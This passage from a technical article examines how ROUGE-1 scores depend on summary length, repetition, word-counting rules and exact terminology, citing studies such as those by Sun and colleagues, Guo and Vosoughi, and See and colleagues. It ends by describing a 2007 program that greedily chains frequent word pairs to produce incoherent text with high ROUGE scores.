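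BERTScore isn't always better than ROUGE-1. On GUMSum, its rankings were much less stable than ROUGE-1's, although with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by 1/3.

### Where exact words carry the meaning

These problems are smaller when only one wording is acceptable. If a contract defines "the Supplier", a translation that switches to "the vendor" halfway through may be ambiguous, so a lower score is appropriate. Rudd and colleagues recommend ROUGE for answers that must contain certain key terms and for summaries that must follow a set length and style.

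A patent's claims define what it protects, and their wording has to be precise. *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims* (2025) found that similarity in meaning agreed only weakly with experts' ratings of claims, since a claim can be close in meaning to a good one and still fail the requirements of patent examination. This removes one reason to prefer scores based on meaning, but it doesn't show that word overlap works well. *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI patent agents, scores English-to-Chinese translations with the average of ROUGE-1 F1 and METEOR, and separately checks whether each translation contains all the required terms. The separate check measures terminology more directly, because ROUGE-1 gives required terms no more weight than other words.

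ROUGE-1 may also suit legal summaries better than news. In Schluter's experiment, the best possible extracts from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights scored 84, compared with 50 for news. Length probably explains some of the gap, since the court summaries could be up to 805 words long and longer summaries tend to score higher.

The argument from exact terms doesn't hold for every patent document. The description in a patent explains the invention at length, and two good descriptions of the same invention can be worded and organized very differently. In *Pat-DEVAL* (2026), the correlation between ROUGE-L and experts' ratings of 146 descriptions was only 0.09. *PatRe* (2026), which had language models do the work of patent examiners, found almost no relation between ROUGE-L and whether the model reached the right decision (a Kendall's tau of 0.03). ROUGE-1 might do somewhat better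 than ROUGE-L, but it also counts only exact word matches. Among patent summaries, *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that those with a lot of copied text had high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity.

ROUGE-1 gives no extra weight to important words, even in a patent claim, where a small difference in wording can change what is protected. In US patent law, a claim to a product "comprising" three parts also covers products with additional parts, but a claim to one "consisting of" three parts does not. If a candidate matches a 100-word reference claim except that it replaces "comprising" with "consisting of", its ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.985, although it protects much less.

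## How length changes the score

A longer candidate has more words that might match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score can change even when its quality stays the same. The size and direction of the change depend on whether the score is recall, precision or F1.

### Adding words to a candidate

Suppose a system adds *k* words to a candidate, and this produces *j* new matches. The candidate now has *c + k* words and *m + j* matches, while the reference still has *r* words.

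Recall goes from *m/r* to *(m + j)/r*. It can never fall, because added words can't undo a match, so no extract from an article can have higher recall than the article itself. Human scores have the same weakness if they measure only how much of the reference a summary covers. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) had annotators check which reference facts appear in each summary. They point out that a summary identical to the article would get a perfect score.

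If a candidate has *c* words, *m* of which match the reference, then adding *k* words, *j* of which match, changes precision from *m/c* to *(m + j)/(c + k)*. Precision rises only if the new words match at a higher rate than the old ones. This becomes less likely as the candidate grows, because clipping counts each word in the reference at most once, so fewer are left to match.

F1 can go either way. Using the short formula from the first section, it rises when

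$$\frac{2(m+j)}{c+k+r} > \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

$$j(c+r) > mk, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{j}{k} > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

So F1 rises if the share of added words that match is more than half the current F1, which is the *break-even match rate*. The rate is half of F1 because a new match pairs two words but adds only one to the total length *c + r*, which already includes the reference's words.

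For example, take a reference of 60 words and a candidate of 50 words with 22 matches. F1 is 44/110, or 0.40, so the break-even match rate is 0.20. If the system adds 30 words, F1 rises only if more than six of them match.

| | Original candidate | 30 more words, 8 matches | 30 more words, 4 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Matches | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| Recall | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
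| Precision | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| F1 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.371 |

In the middle column, about one in four added words matched, compared with 44% of the original words, but F1 rose by almost three points on the 0–100 scale. That increase is more than five times the average gap between the top five models in Grusky's table.

The rule works in reverse when someone shortens a text. If an editor deletes ten words from the original candidate, three of which match the reference, precision rises from 0.440 to 0.475, but F1 falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Deleting ten words raises F1 only if fewer than two of them match.

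Weak candidates gain more easily from extra words than strong ones. A candidate with an F1 of 0.20 gains if more than one in ten of the added words match, while a candidate with an F1 of 0.60 needs more than three in ten. The same added sentence can therefore raise the score of a poor summary and lower the score of a good one.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the equivalent result for classification, where a program decides which items belong to a category. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* shows that a program with accurate probabilities gets the best F1 by accepting every item whose probability of belonging is at least half of that best F1. In ROUGE-1 terms, each word of the candidate is an item the program has accepted, and each match is a correct decision. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives this threshold in a few lines by writing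 F1 in a form equivalent to 2*m*/(*c + r*).

Lipton and colleagues also looked at a program that has no information about the items and gives them all the same probability *b* of belonging. Its expected F1 is 2*bc*/(*a + c*), where *c* is the number of items it accepts and *a* the number that really belong. This rises with *c*, so accepting every item gives the highest expected F1. If a text's words matched at a constant rate, its F1 would likewise rise with every extra word, however low the rate. The F1 of real texts rises only up to a point, because clipping lowers the match rate as the reference runs out of unmatched words.

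### Very short references

When the reference is very short, extra words can give a correct answer a lower F1 than a wrong one. For example, if the question is who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize and the reference is "Marie Curie", the correct answer "The first woman ever to win a Nobel Prize was Marie Curie" has a recall of 1.0. But only two of its 12 words match, so its F1 is 4/14, or 0.29. The wrong answer "Pierre Curie" has an F1 of 0.50 because one of its two words matches.

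Because the length of the shorter text limits the number of matches, F1 can't exceed twice that length divided by the combined length. For a two-word reference, the highest possible scores are:

| Words in candidate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Against a two-word reference, any answer of 12 words or more has a ROUGE-1 F1 score below 0.3, which matters when researchers use a ROUGE cutoff to decide whether answers are correct. For longer references too, the highest possible score depends only on the ratio of the lengths. A candidate twice or half as long as its reference can score at most 0.67.

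### From fixed lengths to F1

Length caused few problems for early users of ROUGE because they compared summaries of the same length. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) lists the seven most-cited summarization papers from 2000 to 2015. All seven compared systems at equal length, although two fixed the number of sentences instead of words. Early users normally reported ROUGE recall, which Hong and colleagues describe as the ROUGE score that agrees best with manual evaluations.

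NIST's length limits for DUC gave systems an incentive to keep writing until the program cut them off, even in the middle of a sentence. Some final sentences in the summaries that Hong and colleagues collected were cut off this way.

A ranking at one length may also not hold at another. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018) compared the human rankings of the DUC 2001 systems at the four target lengths and found a correlation of only 0.61 between the rankings at 50 and 400 words. The best system at 50 words came sixth at 200 and at 400.

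DUC 2002 tried rewarding brevity instead. Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, give the formula for the adjusted human score:

$$\text{adjusted coverage} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{coverage} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{brevity}$$

Brevity is the unused share of the target length, or zero if the summary reaches the target. A 100-word summary with coverage of 0.30 scores 0.20, while a 50-word summary with coverage of 0.24 scores 0.33.

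Over and Liggett thought the adjustment seemed to work, but noted that the right size for the bonus depends on the application. One third was probably too much. An empty summary would have a brevity of 1 and an adjusted score of 0.33. The assessors found no coverage for 62% of the units in the references, so average coverage can't have been much above 0.38 and was probably well below it. A typical full-length summary would therefore have scored lower than an empty one.

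From about 2015, researchers trained neural networks on pairs of articles and summaries, and a network's output usually had no fixed length. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), which introduced the CNN and *Daily Mail* summarization data, explains the move to F1. Recall with a length limit requires researchers to choose the limit, which varies between data sets and makes results hard to compare. Recall without a limit unfairly favors longer summaries. F1 "can penalize longer summaries, while not imposing a specific length restriction".

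The same paper shows how the choice of score can influence what a system writes. On a news headline data set scored with F1, the networks wrote about 8 words on average, close to the references' 8.7. For the DUC 2004 test, which is scored with recall at 75 bytes, the researchers blocked the signal that ends a summary so that the networks always wrote exactly 30 words, more than enough to reach that limit.

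According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the neural summarization literature adopted F1 without further discussion. But by the break-even rule, extra words lower F1 only if their match rate is below half the current score, and nobody had checked whether that is true of the extra words in real summaries.

### Length and F1 in real summaries

Sun and colleagues first used three simple methods to produce summaries of 50 to 300 words for the CNN and *Daily Mail* test articles. One copied sentences from the beginning of the article, one picked sentences at random, and one (TextRank) picked the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. They also used a neural network, the Pointer-Generator, to produce summaries of several lengths up to about 150 words.

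As summaries got longer, recall kept rising and precision kept falling for all four systems. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly, and every system had reached its highest F1 by 100 words. So F1 does penalize length, but the penalty starts late. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) measured 500 of the references and found an average length of about 55 words.

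The 16 systems that Sun and colleagues then compared all produced summaries averaging between 43 and 85 words, a range where F1 still rises with length. To isolate the effect of length, they calculated the F1 that randomly chosen sentences from the article would get at each system's average length. That score rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words.

With references of 55 words, an F1 of 0.245 at 43 words means about 12 matches, and 0.296 at 85 words means about 21. This means roughly one in five of the extra random words matched, which is above the random summaries' break-even rate of 0.12 to 0.15. A good system with an F1 of 0.40 has a break-even rate of 0.20, so adding random sentences would do little or nothing for its score. To gain from length, it needs sentences that are at least somewhat relevant, such as the next ones in a news article.

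Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same length. A result of 1.40 means the system scores 40% higher than random selection. The table shows eight of the 16 systems.

| System | Words | F1 | Random F1 | Ratio | Rank by F1 | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.541 | 2 | 1 |
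| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 | 4 | 11 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 | 5 | 5 |
| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 | 12 | 15 |
| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 | 13 (tied) | 3 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 | 15 | 13 |

Lead-3 drops from fourth place by F1 to eleventh by the ratio. Many papers had reported neural systems that failed to beat it, but part of its advantage came from writing the longest summaries. The two latent extractive systems also change places. The first selects whole sentences from the article, and the second then shortens them. Shortening lowers F1 from 0.409 to 0.362 but raises the ratio from 1.384 to 1.473. The two best systems stay on top by either measure, so length doesn't explain the whole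 ranking.

Dividing by the random score favors short summaries, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because their random score is low and the same gain over it is a larger percentage. Subtracting the random score instead keeps the compressed system ahead, but only slightly. It scores 11.7 points above random selection, compared with 11.3 for the uncompressed system. Rankings by the ratio also still depend somewhat on length. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.21 for the ratio, compared with 0.50 for F1.

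Later systems show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues compared neural systems on the CNN and *Daily Mail* data and found that every system's summaries were longer on average than the references. One system, GSum, wrote summaries about 40% longer than those of another, GLOBAL, with nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1. A reader who saw only the scores would think the two systems were nearly equivalent.

### Whether longer summaries are better

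Correcting for length is right only if the extra words are worth little to the reader. Sun and colleagues tested this in a small study with paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The summaries were the openings of news articles, cut to at most 50, 70, 90 or 110 words. The workers saw each summary next to the reference and were told to assume that the reference contained all the key points. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the summary captured those points and how efficiently it did so.

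| Maximum length | Average length | Informativeness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 words | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 words | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 words | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness rose at every step, as expected, because each longer summary contains the shorter ones. Efficiency moved up and down without a clear pattern, though the shortest summaries had the highest rating. In a related test with summaries from six systems, the correlation between length and informativeness was 0.96. So part of what ROUGE-1 rewards in longer summaries is real value, at least up to about 90 words. Neither the ratings nor ROUGE-1 can show how much that value matters to a reader in a hurry.

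Human ratings may have a length bias too. Liu and colleagues collected ratings from annotators who didn't see the article, so they couldn't tell whether the extra words in a longer text were accurate or important. These annotators' preferences still had a strong positive correlation with length. The workers in Sun and colleagues' second test could compare the text with the reference, which makes their ratings better evidence, but four lengths of a single method is a small sample.

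### Estimating the effect for many metrics

Guo and Vosoughi (*Length Does Matter*, 2023) measured the effect of length on 14 metrics. They used three language models to summarize CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, how-to guides from WikiHow, and Reddit posts. Longer articles have longer summaries and are harder to summarize, so the researchers sorted the texts into ten groups by article length and ten by reference length. They then fitted a statistical model, a Bayesian network, that predicts the score from the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary.

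They used this model to calculate how much the score changes when a summary moves up one tenth in the ranking by length (for example, from the shortest tenth to the second-shortest) and everything else stays the same. To separate length from quality, they repeated the calculation after shuffling the summaries so that each reference was paired with a summary of a different article. The table shows the average change in points on the 0–100 scale.

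| Metric | CNN/*Daily Mail* | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +1.43 | +0.32 |
| ROUGE-1, shuffled | +0.46 | +0.86 | +0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.39 | +1.10 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-2, shuffled | +0.03 | +0.44 | +0.02 |
| BERTScore | +0.27 | +0.26 | −1.10 |
| BERTScore, shuffled | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

On the news articles and WikiHow guides, all 14 metrics rose with summary length. For news, the ROUGE-1 increase per step adds up to about 6.5 points over the nine steps from the shortest tenth of summaries to the longest. About 60% of the effect of length on ROUGE-1 for news and WikiHow, and nearly all of it for Reddit, remained when the summaries were unrelated to the references. More of the effect remained for ROUGE-1 than for ROUGE-2, presumably because unrelated texts share function words but few word pairs.

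The shuffled figure may somewhat overstate how much length alone contributes to the real pairs' scores. Shuffled pairs have low scores, and the break-even rule implies that extra words raise a low score more easily than a high one. Guo and Vosoughi also don't state whether their ROUGE-1 is recall or F1, and recall would rise with length in any case.

They then used the Bayesian network to correct the scores. For each summary, the network predicts one score for its actual length, *ŝ<sub>g</sub>*, and another for a summary as long as the reference, *ŝ<sub>r</sub>*. The corrected score takes away part of the relative difference:

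$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - \alpha \, s \, \frac{\hat{s}_g - \hat{s}_r}{\hat{s}_g}$$

The setting α determines how much of the predicted length effect the correction removes. If a summary scores 40, and the network predicts a score of 42 for its length and 40 for the reference's length, the corrected score is 38.1 with α = 1 and 39.5 with α = ¼.

To test the correction, Guo and Vosoughi ranked 14 summarization systems by each metric and by human ratings of coherence on 100 articles from SummEval. Setting α = ¼ raised the agreement between the metric and human rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, by an average of 0.1 across the 14 metrics. Agreement improved the most for METEOR, from 0.30 to 0.61, and for chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, from 0.34 to 0.62.

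For ROUGE-1, however, the correction made the agreement worse.

| Version of ROUGE-1 | Agreement with coherence ratings (tau) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.36 |
| Divided by random sentences of equal length | 0.25 |
| Bayesian correction | 0.30 |
| Same correction with a linear regression | 0.41 |

These differences are small. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.02, so the drop from 0.36 to 0.30 amounts to reversing about three pairs. Coherence is also an odd standard for a correction to ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, and ratings of how much important content a summary has would have been a more direct test. Guo and Vosoughi chose α using results from the same 100 articles, so the gains for the other metrics might be smaller on new data.

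The test shows that removing the effect of length doesn't necessarily bring ROUGE-1 closer to human judgment. If people prefer somewhat longer summaries, correcting for length removes credit for something they value along with the bias.

### Length penalties and fixed-length comparisons

Another approach is to multiply a score by a penalty that depends on length. Liu and colleagues did this with a human score, the share of facts from the reference that annotators found in the summary. With |*s*| and |*r*| as the number of words in the summary and the reference, the penalty is

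$$p = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

The penalty multiplies the score by 1 for any summary no longer than the reference, and by a smaller number as the summary gets longer. It reverses BLEU's penalty, which lowers the scores of texts that are too short. With α = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their own version, a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 85% of its score.

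Both groups chose α so that the corrected score would have almost no correlation with length. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the correlation fell from 0.27 to −0.01. Choosing α this way assumes that longer summaries are on average no better than shorter ones, which conflicts with the informativeness ratings above. It also assumes that the reference has the right length. Sun and colleagues rejected this kind of penalty because a reference's length can be an arbitrary result of how a newspaper lays out its highlights.

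The penalty can noticeably change a comparison. Without the penalty, GSum scored 44.5 out of 100 and another system, CTRLSum, scored 44.6. With it, GSum, whose summaries were seven words longer on average, fell more than a point behind.

Language models made the problem more visible, because researchers often use them without training them on a data set's references, so the models don't learn the usual length. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BART, a smaller model trained on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. GPT-4's summaries averaged 103 tokens and BART's 70, while the references averaged 58. Annotators found slightly more of the reference's facts in GPT-4's summaries (55% compared with 51%), but GPT-4 had lower ROUGE-2 recall (0.19 compared with 0.23) and much lower ROUGE-2 F1 (0.13 compared with 0.20). Different wording explains the gap in recall, and the extra length probably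 explains most of the additional gap in F1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 273 tokens, partly because it sometimes repeated the same sentence over and over. Its ROUGE-2 recall equaled BART's, but its F1 was 0.14.

Some recent work returns to fixed lengths. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which compares summaries by people and language models, keeps only articles whose human summary has between 95 and 105 words. It does this partly because of ROUGE and partly because LLM judges may also favor longer texts. As a result, its findings apply only to articles that people summarize in about 100 words. *SCURank* (2026), a method for ranking several summaries of the same article by the information in them, adjusts its scoring to minimize the correlation between final rank and word count, and so makes the same assumption as the penalties. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*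 (2025) compares the summary with the article instead of a reference and explicitly rewards conciseness.

Shapira and colleagues suggested having every system write summaries at several lengths and comparing them one length at a time, which needs no correction. Writing references for each length would be expensive, so they tested whether a single set of short ones would be enough. They used three 50-word references per set of articles to score the DUC 2001 summaries of all four lengths by ROUGE-1 recall. The average correlation with the human scores was 0.87, compared with 0.86 when each summary was scored against references of its own length.

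The result comes from 14 systems from 2001, and Shapira and colleagues called for a repeat on newer data. But with a shared reference, we can also see how a system uses extra space. One of the DUC systems gained so little beyond 200 words that its 400-word summaries had lower recall than the 200-word summaries of the other systems in the comparison.

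## What repetition does to the score

Repeating words makes a text longer, so the break-even rule from the previous section applies. The effect on the score depends on whether the added copies still match words in the reference.

Clipping limits the matches a candidate can gain by repeating a word, but doesn't rule them out. If the reference contains "the" three times and the candidate contains it once, adding "the" twice more to the candidate produces two more matches. Each one raises recall and F1, and also raises precision unless it is already 1. A fourth "the" has nothing left to match, so recall stays the same while precision and F1 fall.

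A candidate can gain the most recall by repeating function words, because references repeat them most. The documentation on GitHub for the Python package *rouge* includes an example whose reference is a 73-word notice about a CNN program for students. The notice has 49 different words, and the other 24 repeat earlier ones. Of these 24, 15 are function words, including six extra uses of "the" and three of "a". Most of the rest are words for the notice's subject, such as "student" and "news". A candidate that contained each of the 49 words once would have a recall of 0.67, and it could gain the remaining third only by repeating some of those words.

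### Three ways to count a repeated word

Some programs count only the distinct words in each text instead of clipping, and a carelessly written one could count every repetition of a candidate word that occurs anywhere in the reference. The three methods give similar scores for ordinary text but very different scores for repetitive text.

Writing the candidate from the first section, "the cat sat on the mat", twice gives "the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat". The reference is still "the cat sat on the mat near the door".

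| Counting rule | Copies | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Clipping | 2 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Distinct words only | 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Distinct words only | 2 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.83 |
| No clipping | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| No clipping | 2 | 12/9 = 1.33 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.14 |

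With clipping, the second copy adds one match, for the third "the" in the reference. Its other five words add no matches, so F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.67. A third copy would leave recall at 0.78 and lower F1 to 0.52.

If only distinct words count, the second copy doesn't change the score because it adds no new words. Reusing individual words has no effect either. This rule therefore generally penalizes length less, since an added sentence increases the candidate's counted length only by the words it doesn't already contain.

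Without clipping, each added copy of a matching word raises recall, and both recall and F1 can exceed 1. A recall above 1 therefore means the program is faulty.

Counting only distinct words has its own drawback, because it ignores repetition that the reference also contains. In July 2021, on GitHub's *Issues* page for the *rouge* package, a user asked what the right result was for the candidate "1 2 1 2" and the reference "1 2 3 4 5 1 2 6". With clipping, all four words of the candidate match, which gives a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. With distinct words, two of the reference's six distinct words match, which gives 0.33 and 0.50. Lin's definition uses the maximum number of co-occurring units, so the clipped figures follow it.

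### Which rule common packages use

Most of the widely used Python packages clip, meaning they count a repeated word at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022) must follow the same rule as Lin's original program, since their ROUGE-1 scores without stemming all agreed in Grusky's test. The test used three-sentence summaries, and nearly all texts of that length repeat a word like "the", so a different rule for repeated words would have produced thousands of mismatches.

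The ROUGE metrics from Hugging Face and Lightning AI follow Google's package, so they should clip as well, and so does MMEval.

PaddleNLP, a language-processing library built on Baidu's PaddlePaddle, collects the words of each text in a set, which keeps one copy of each. It then divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the reference, so repetition can't change this form of recall.

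The *rouge* package is harder to classify. Its "exclusive" option makes it count only distinct words, but the example in its documentation divides by full text length for ROUGE-1 and by the number of distinct words for ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-1 precision of 0.636 and recall of 0.384 are 28/44 and 28/73, where 28 is the clipped number of matches. The ROUGE-L precision and recall are 19/36 and 19/49.

An installed copy may not produce the documented scores. A second user reported in March 2023 that the package's code doesn't match the formula in Lin's paper. Grusky measured a 98% error rate for the package's ROUGE-1 scores. Counting each distinct word only once could explain that rate, but Grusky doesn't give the cause, and a different way of splitting words could have the same effect.

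Running the documented example shows which method a copy of the package uses. A ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.479 means that it clips, and 0.494 means that it counts distinct words. Any other package can be tested by scoring a text, and then the same text written twice, against a single reference. If precision falls, the package clips. If nothing changes, it counts distinct words. The test is also useful for code that researchers wrote themselves, since Grusky found several such programs but tested only packages that more than one paper used.

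### Repeated answers

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested the effect of repetition on real outputs. Their system answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and its answers averaged 187 tokens, long enough to become repetitive towards the end. The evaluation compared each answer with several answers by Reddit users and kept the highest score.

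To find out how much of a system's ROUGE-L score came from length alone, researchers cut every answer to its first tenth, first fifth and so on, then repeated that piece until it was as long as the original answer. The first tenth, for example, appeared ten times in a row.

| Part of the answer kept | Tokens kept | ROUGE-L, cut | ROUGE-L, cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
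| First 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| First 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| First 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| All | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Repeating the first tenth gained 0.8 points, while the system's own continuation gained 7.0. So repetition alone raises the score only slightly, and most of the benefit of a longer answer comes from its new words.

Repetition didn't lower the score either, which is surprising for an F-score. Suppose the reference has 100 words. A score of 17.4 for an 18-word piece then means about 10 matched words. Ten copies of the piece would score only about 7 if they matched no more words than one copy does. Part of the explanation may be that ten copies give ten chances to match a "the" or an "of" in the right order. The scoring program may also have divided by the number of distinct words, as the *rouge* package does in its documented ROUGE-L example, so that the extra copies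 didn't count against the score.

In another test, which supports the second explanation, Krishna and colleagues submitted the question itself, copied five times, as the answer. The next table compares this answer with others on the validation questions, using ROUGE-L and unigram F1, which is essentially ROUGE-1 F1. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that look up passages in Wikipedia before answering.

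| Answer | Unigram F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The question, copied five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Random answer to a different question | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |

ROUGE-L counts only the shared words that appear in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L F1 can't be higher than ROUGE-1 F1 if both scores split the texts and measure their lengths in the same way. The copied question scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L and 16.6 on unigram F1, so the two programs must have treated words differently. One may have left out words like "the", or the ROUGE-L program may have ignored repeated words when measuring length.

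Copying the question beat both earlier systems on ROUGE-L but came last on unigram F1, below even a random answer to a different question. On the separate test questions, it narrowly beat RAG on unigram F1 too, by 14.8 to 14.5. Repetition doesn't account for all of its score, since a question shares names and topic words with its answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The system's own answers also scored above the longest human answer on ROUGE-L but slightly below it on unigram F1. When Krishna and colleagues asked volunteers which of the two answers was more coherent and less repetitive, 71% of the 108 ratings favored the human answer and 7% the system's. One system answer uses the phrase "shield your electronics from solar flares" at least three times. It scored 24.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 18.6 for a human answer to the same question.

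### Removing repetition from summaries

See, Liu and Manning (2017) found in *Get To The Point* that the Pointer-Generator, the neural network from the length experiments in the previous section, scored higher on ROUGE once it stopped repeating itself. The network could copy words from a news article as well as choose its own. Its original summaries were mostly accurate but often repeated whole phrases.

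The network writes one word at a time. At each step it spreads its *attention*, a set of weights that add up to 1, over the words of the article. See and colleagues added up the weights from all earlier steps to get a running total for each article word, which they called *coverage*. The network received this total as an extra input. They also added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{coverage loss at step } t = \sum_i \min(a_i^t, c_i^t)$$

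Here $a_i^t$ is the attention on article word *i* at step *t*, and $c_i^t$ is the total attention that word received in earlier steps. If a word's total is 0.9 and its attention is now 0.5, the word adds 0.5 to the penalty. A word that has received no attention yet adds nothing. The penalty was necessary because the extra input alone didn't noticeably reduce repetition.

The additional training took about two hours, compared with more than three days for the original network. Afterwards, the summaries had about as many duplicated phrases as the human references. ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53 and ROUGE-2 from 15.66 to 17.28, with confidence intervals of at most ±0.25. METEOR, counting only exact matches, rose from 15.35 to 17.32.

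Some of this gain comes from cutting wasted words and some from the new content that replaced them. A printed example about the tennis player Andy Murray shows both. Without coverage, both sentences of the summary end with "getting a scare from 21 year-old austrian dominic thiem". With Google's word splitting and no stemming, 14 of its 52 words match the 47-word reference, for an F1 of 0.28. Deleting the second copy of the phrase and the "before" in front of it removes 11 words and no matches, which raises F1 to 0.32. The summary with coverage has other facts in place of the repetition, including the names of the two players who might face Murray next. It has 20 matches in 57 words, for an F1 of 0.38.

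In this example, new content accounts for more of the improvement than the deletion does. This is only one article, though, and one of the 20 matches is accidental, because the "1" in the score "6-1" matches the "1" in "british no 1".

### When repetition pays

With clipping, the break-even rule gives an exact condition for repeating a whole candidate. A second copy adds *c* words. If it produces *j* new matches, F1 rises when

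$$\frac{j}{c} > \frac{m}{c+r}, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{j}{m} > \frac{c}{c+r}$$

The left side of the second form is the increase in matches as a share of the original matches, and the right side depends only on the lengths. A candidate as long as its reference needs 50% more matches from its second copy, a candidate half as long needs 33% more, and a candidate a tenth as long needs 9% more.

Repeating a summary of normal length rarely adds enough matches to raise F1. The Murray summary without coverage would need 53% more matches to keep the same F1 when written twice. The second copy adds only three ("the", "of" and "finals") to the original 14, or 21%, so recall rises from 0.30 to 0.36 but F1 falls from 0.28 to 0.23.

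Repetition can raise the score of a very short candidate. Suppose the reference is "The storm closed the airport, the main bridge and the railway, and the mayor of the city told the schools to stay shut until the end of the week" (29 words), and the candidate is "The storm closed the airport".

| Copies of the candidate | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
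| 2 | 10 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

F1 rises by more than half from one copy to four, and all of the new matches are on "the". Adding "the" seven times to the original five words raises F1 further, to 0.59, with a precision of 1.0. The reference was written to use "the" unusually often, but the effect also occurs with the CNN notice, where "the" is 7 of 73 words. Repeating "the weekly newsquiz tests students" once raises F1 from 0.13 to 0.17.

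Repetition can therefore raise ROUGE-1 recall when nothing limits the candidate's length, but only until the candidate has used each of its words as often as the reference does. This was not much of a problem at DUC, where a repeated sentence took up space that a new one could have filled. Clipped F1 does not reward repetition when the candidate is about as long as the reference or longer. Language models usually write summaries that long, which fits the earlier result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model sometimes repeated a sentence over and over, and it matched BART on ROUGE-2 recall but not on F1. If a program counts each distinct word only once, repetition does not change the score, so a summary that repeats one sentence ten times scores the same as the sentence alone.

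## What happens when a system is tuned to score well

The padded and repetitive texts in the last two sections mostly got their scores by accident. Developers can also aim for a high ROUGE score, either by choosing a system's settings to raise it or by training a neural network to increase it. Both methods favor any change that raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader.

### A program built to fool ROUGE

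*Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool* (Jonas Sjöbergh, 2007) describes a program that produces meaningless text with high ROUGE scores in three steps.

1. The program counts how often each word comes directly after each other word in the articles. In articles about an election, for example, "minister" might come after "prime" 14 times and "time" only once.
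2. It then builds a text one word at a time. At each step, it considers only the words that come after the current word somewhere in the articles, and greedily takes a frequent one without planning ahead.
3. It continues until the text is long enough.

Any two neighboring words look natural because they were neighbors in an article, but the sentences as a whole are incoherent. The text still contains many of the articles' most frequent words, and a human summary of the same articles is likely to contain them too.

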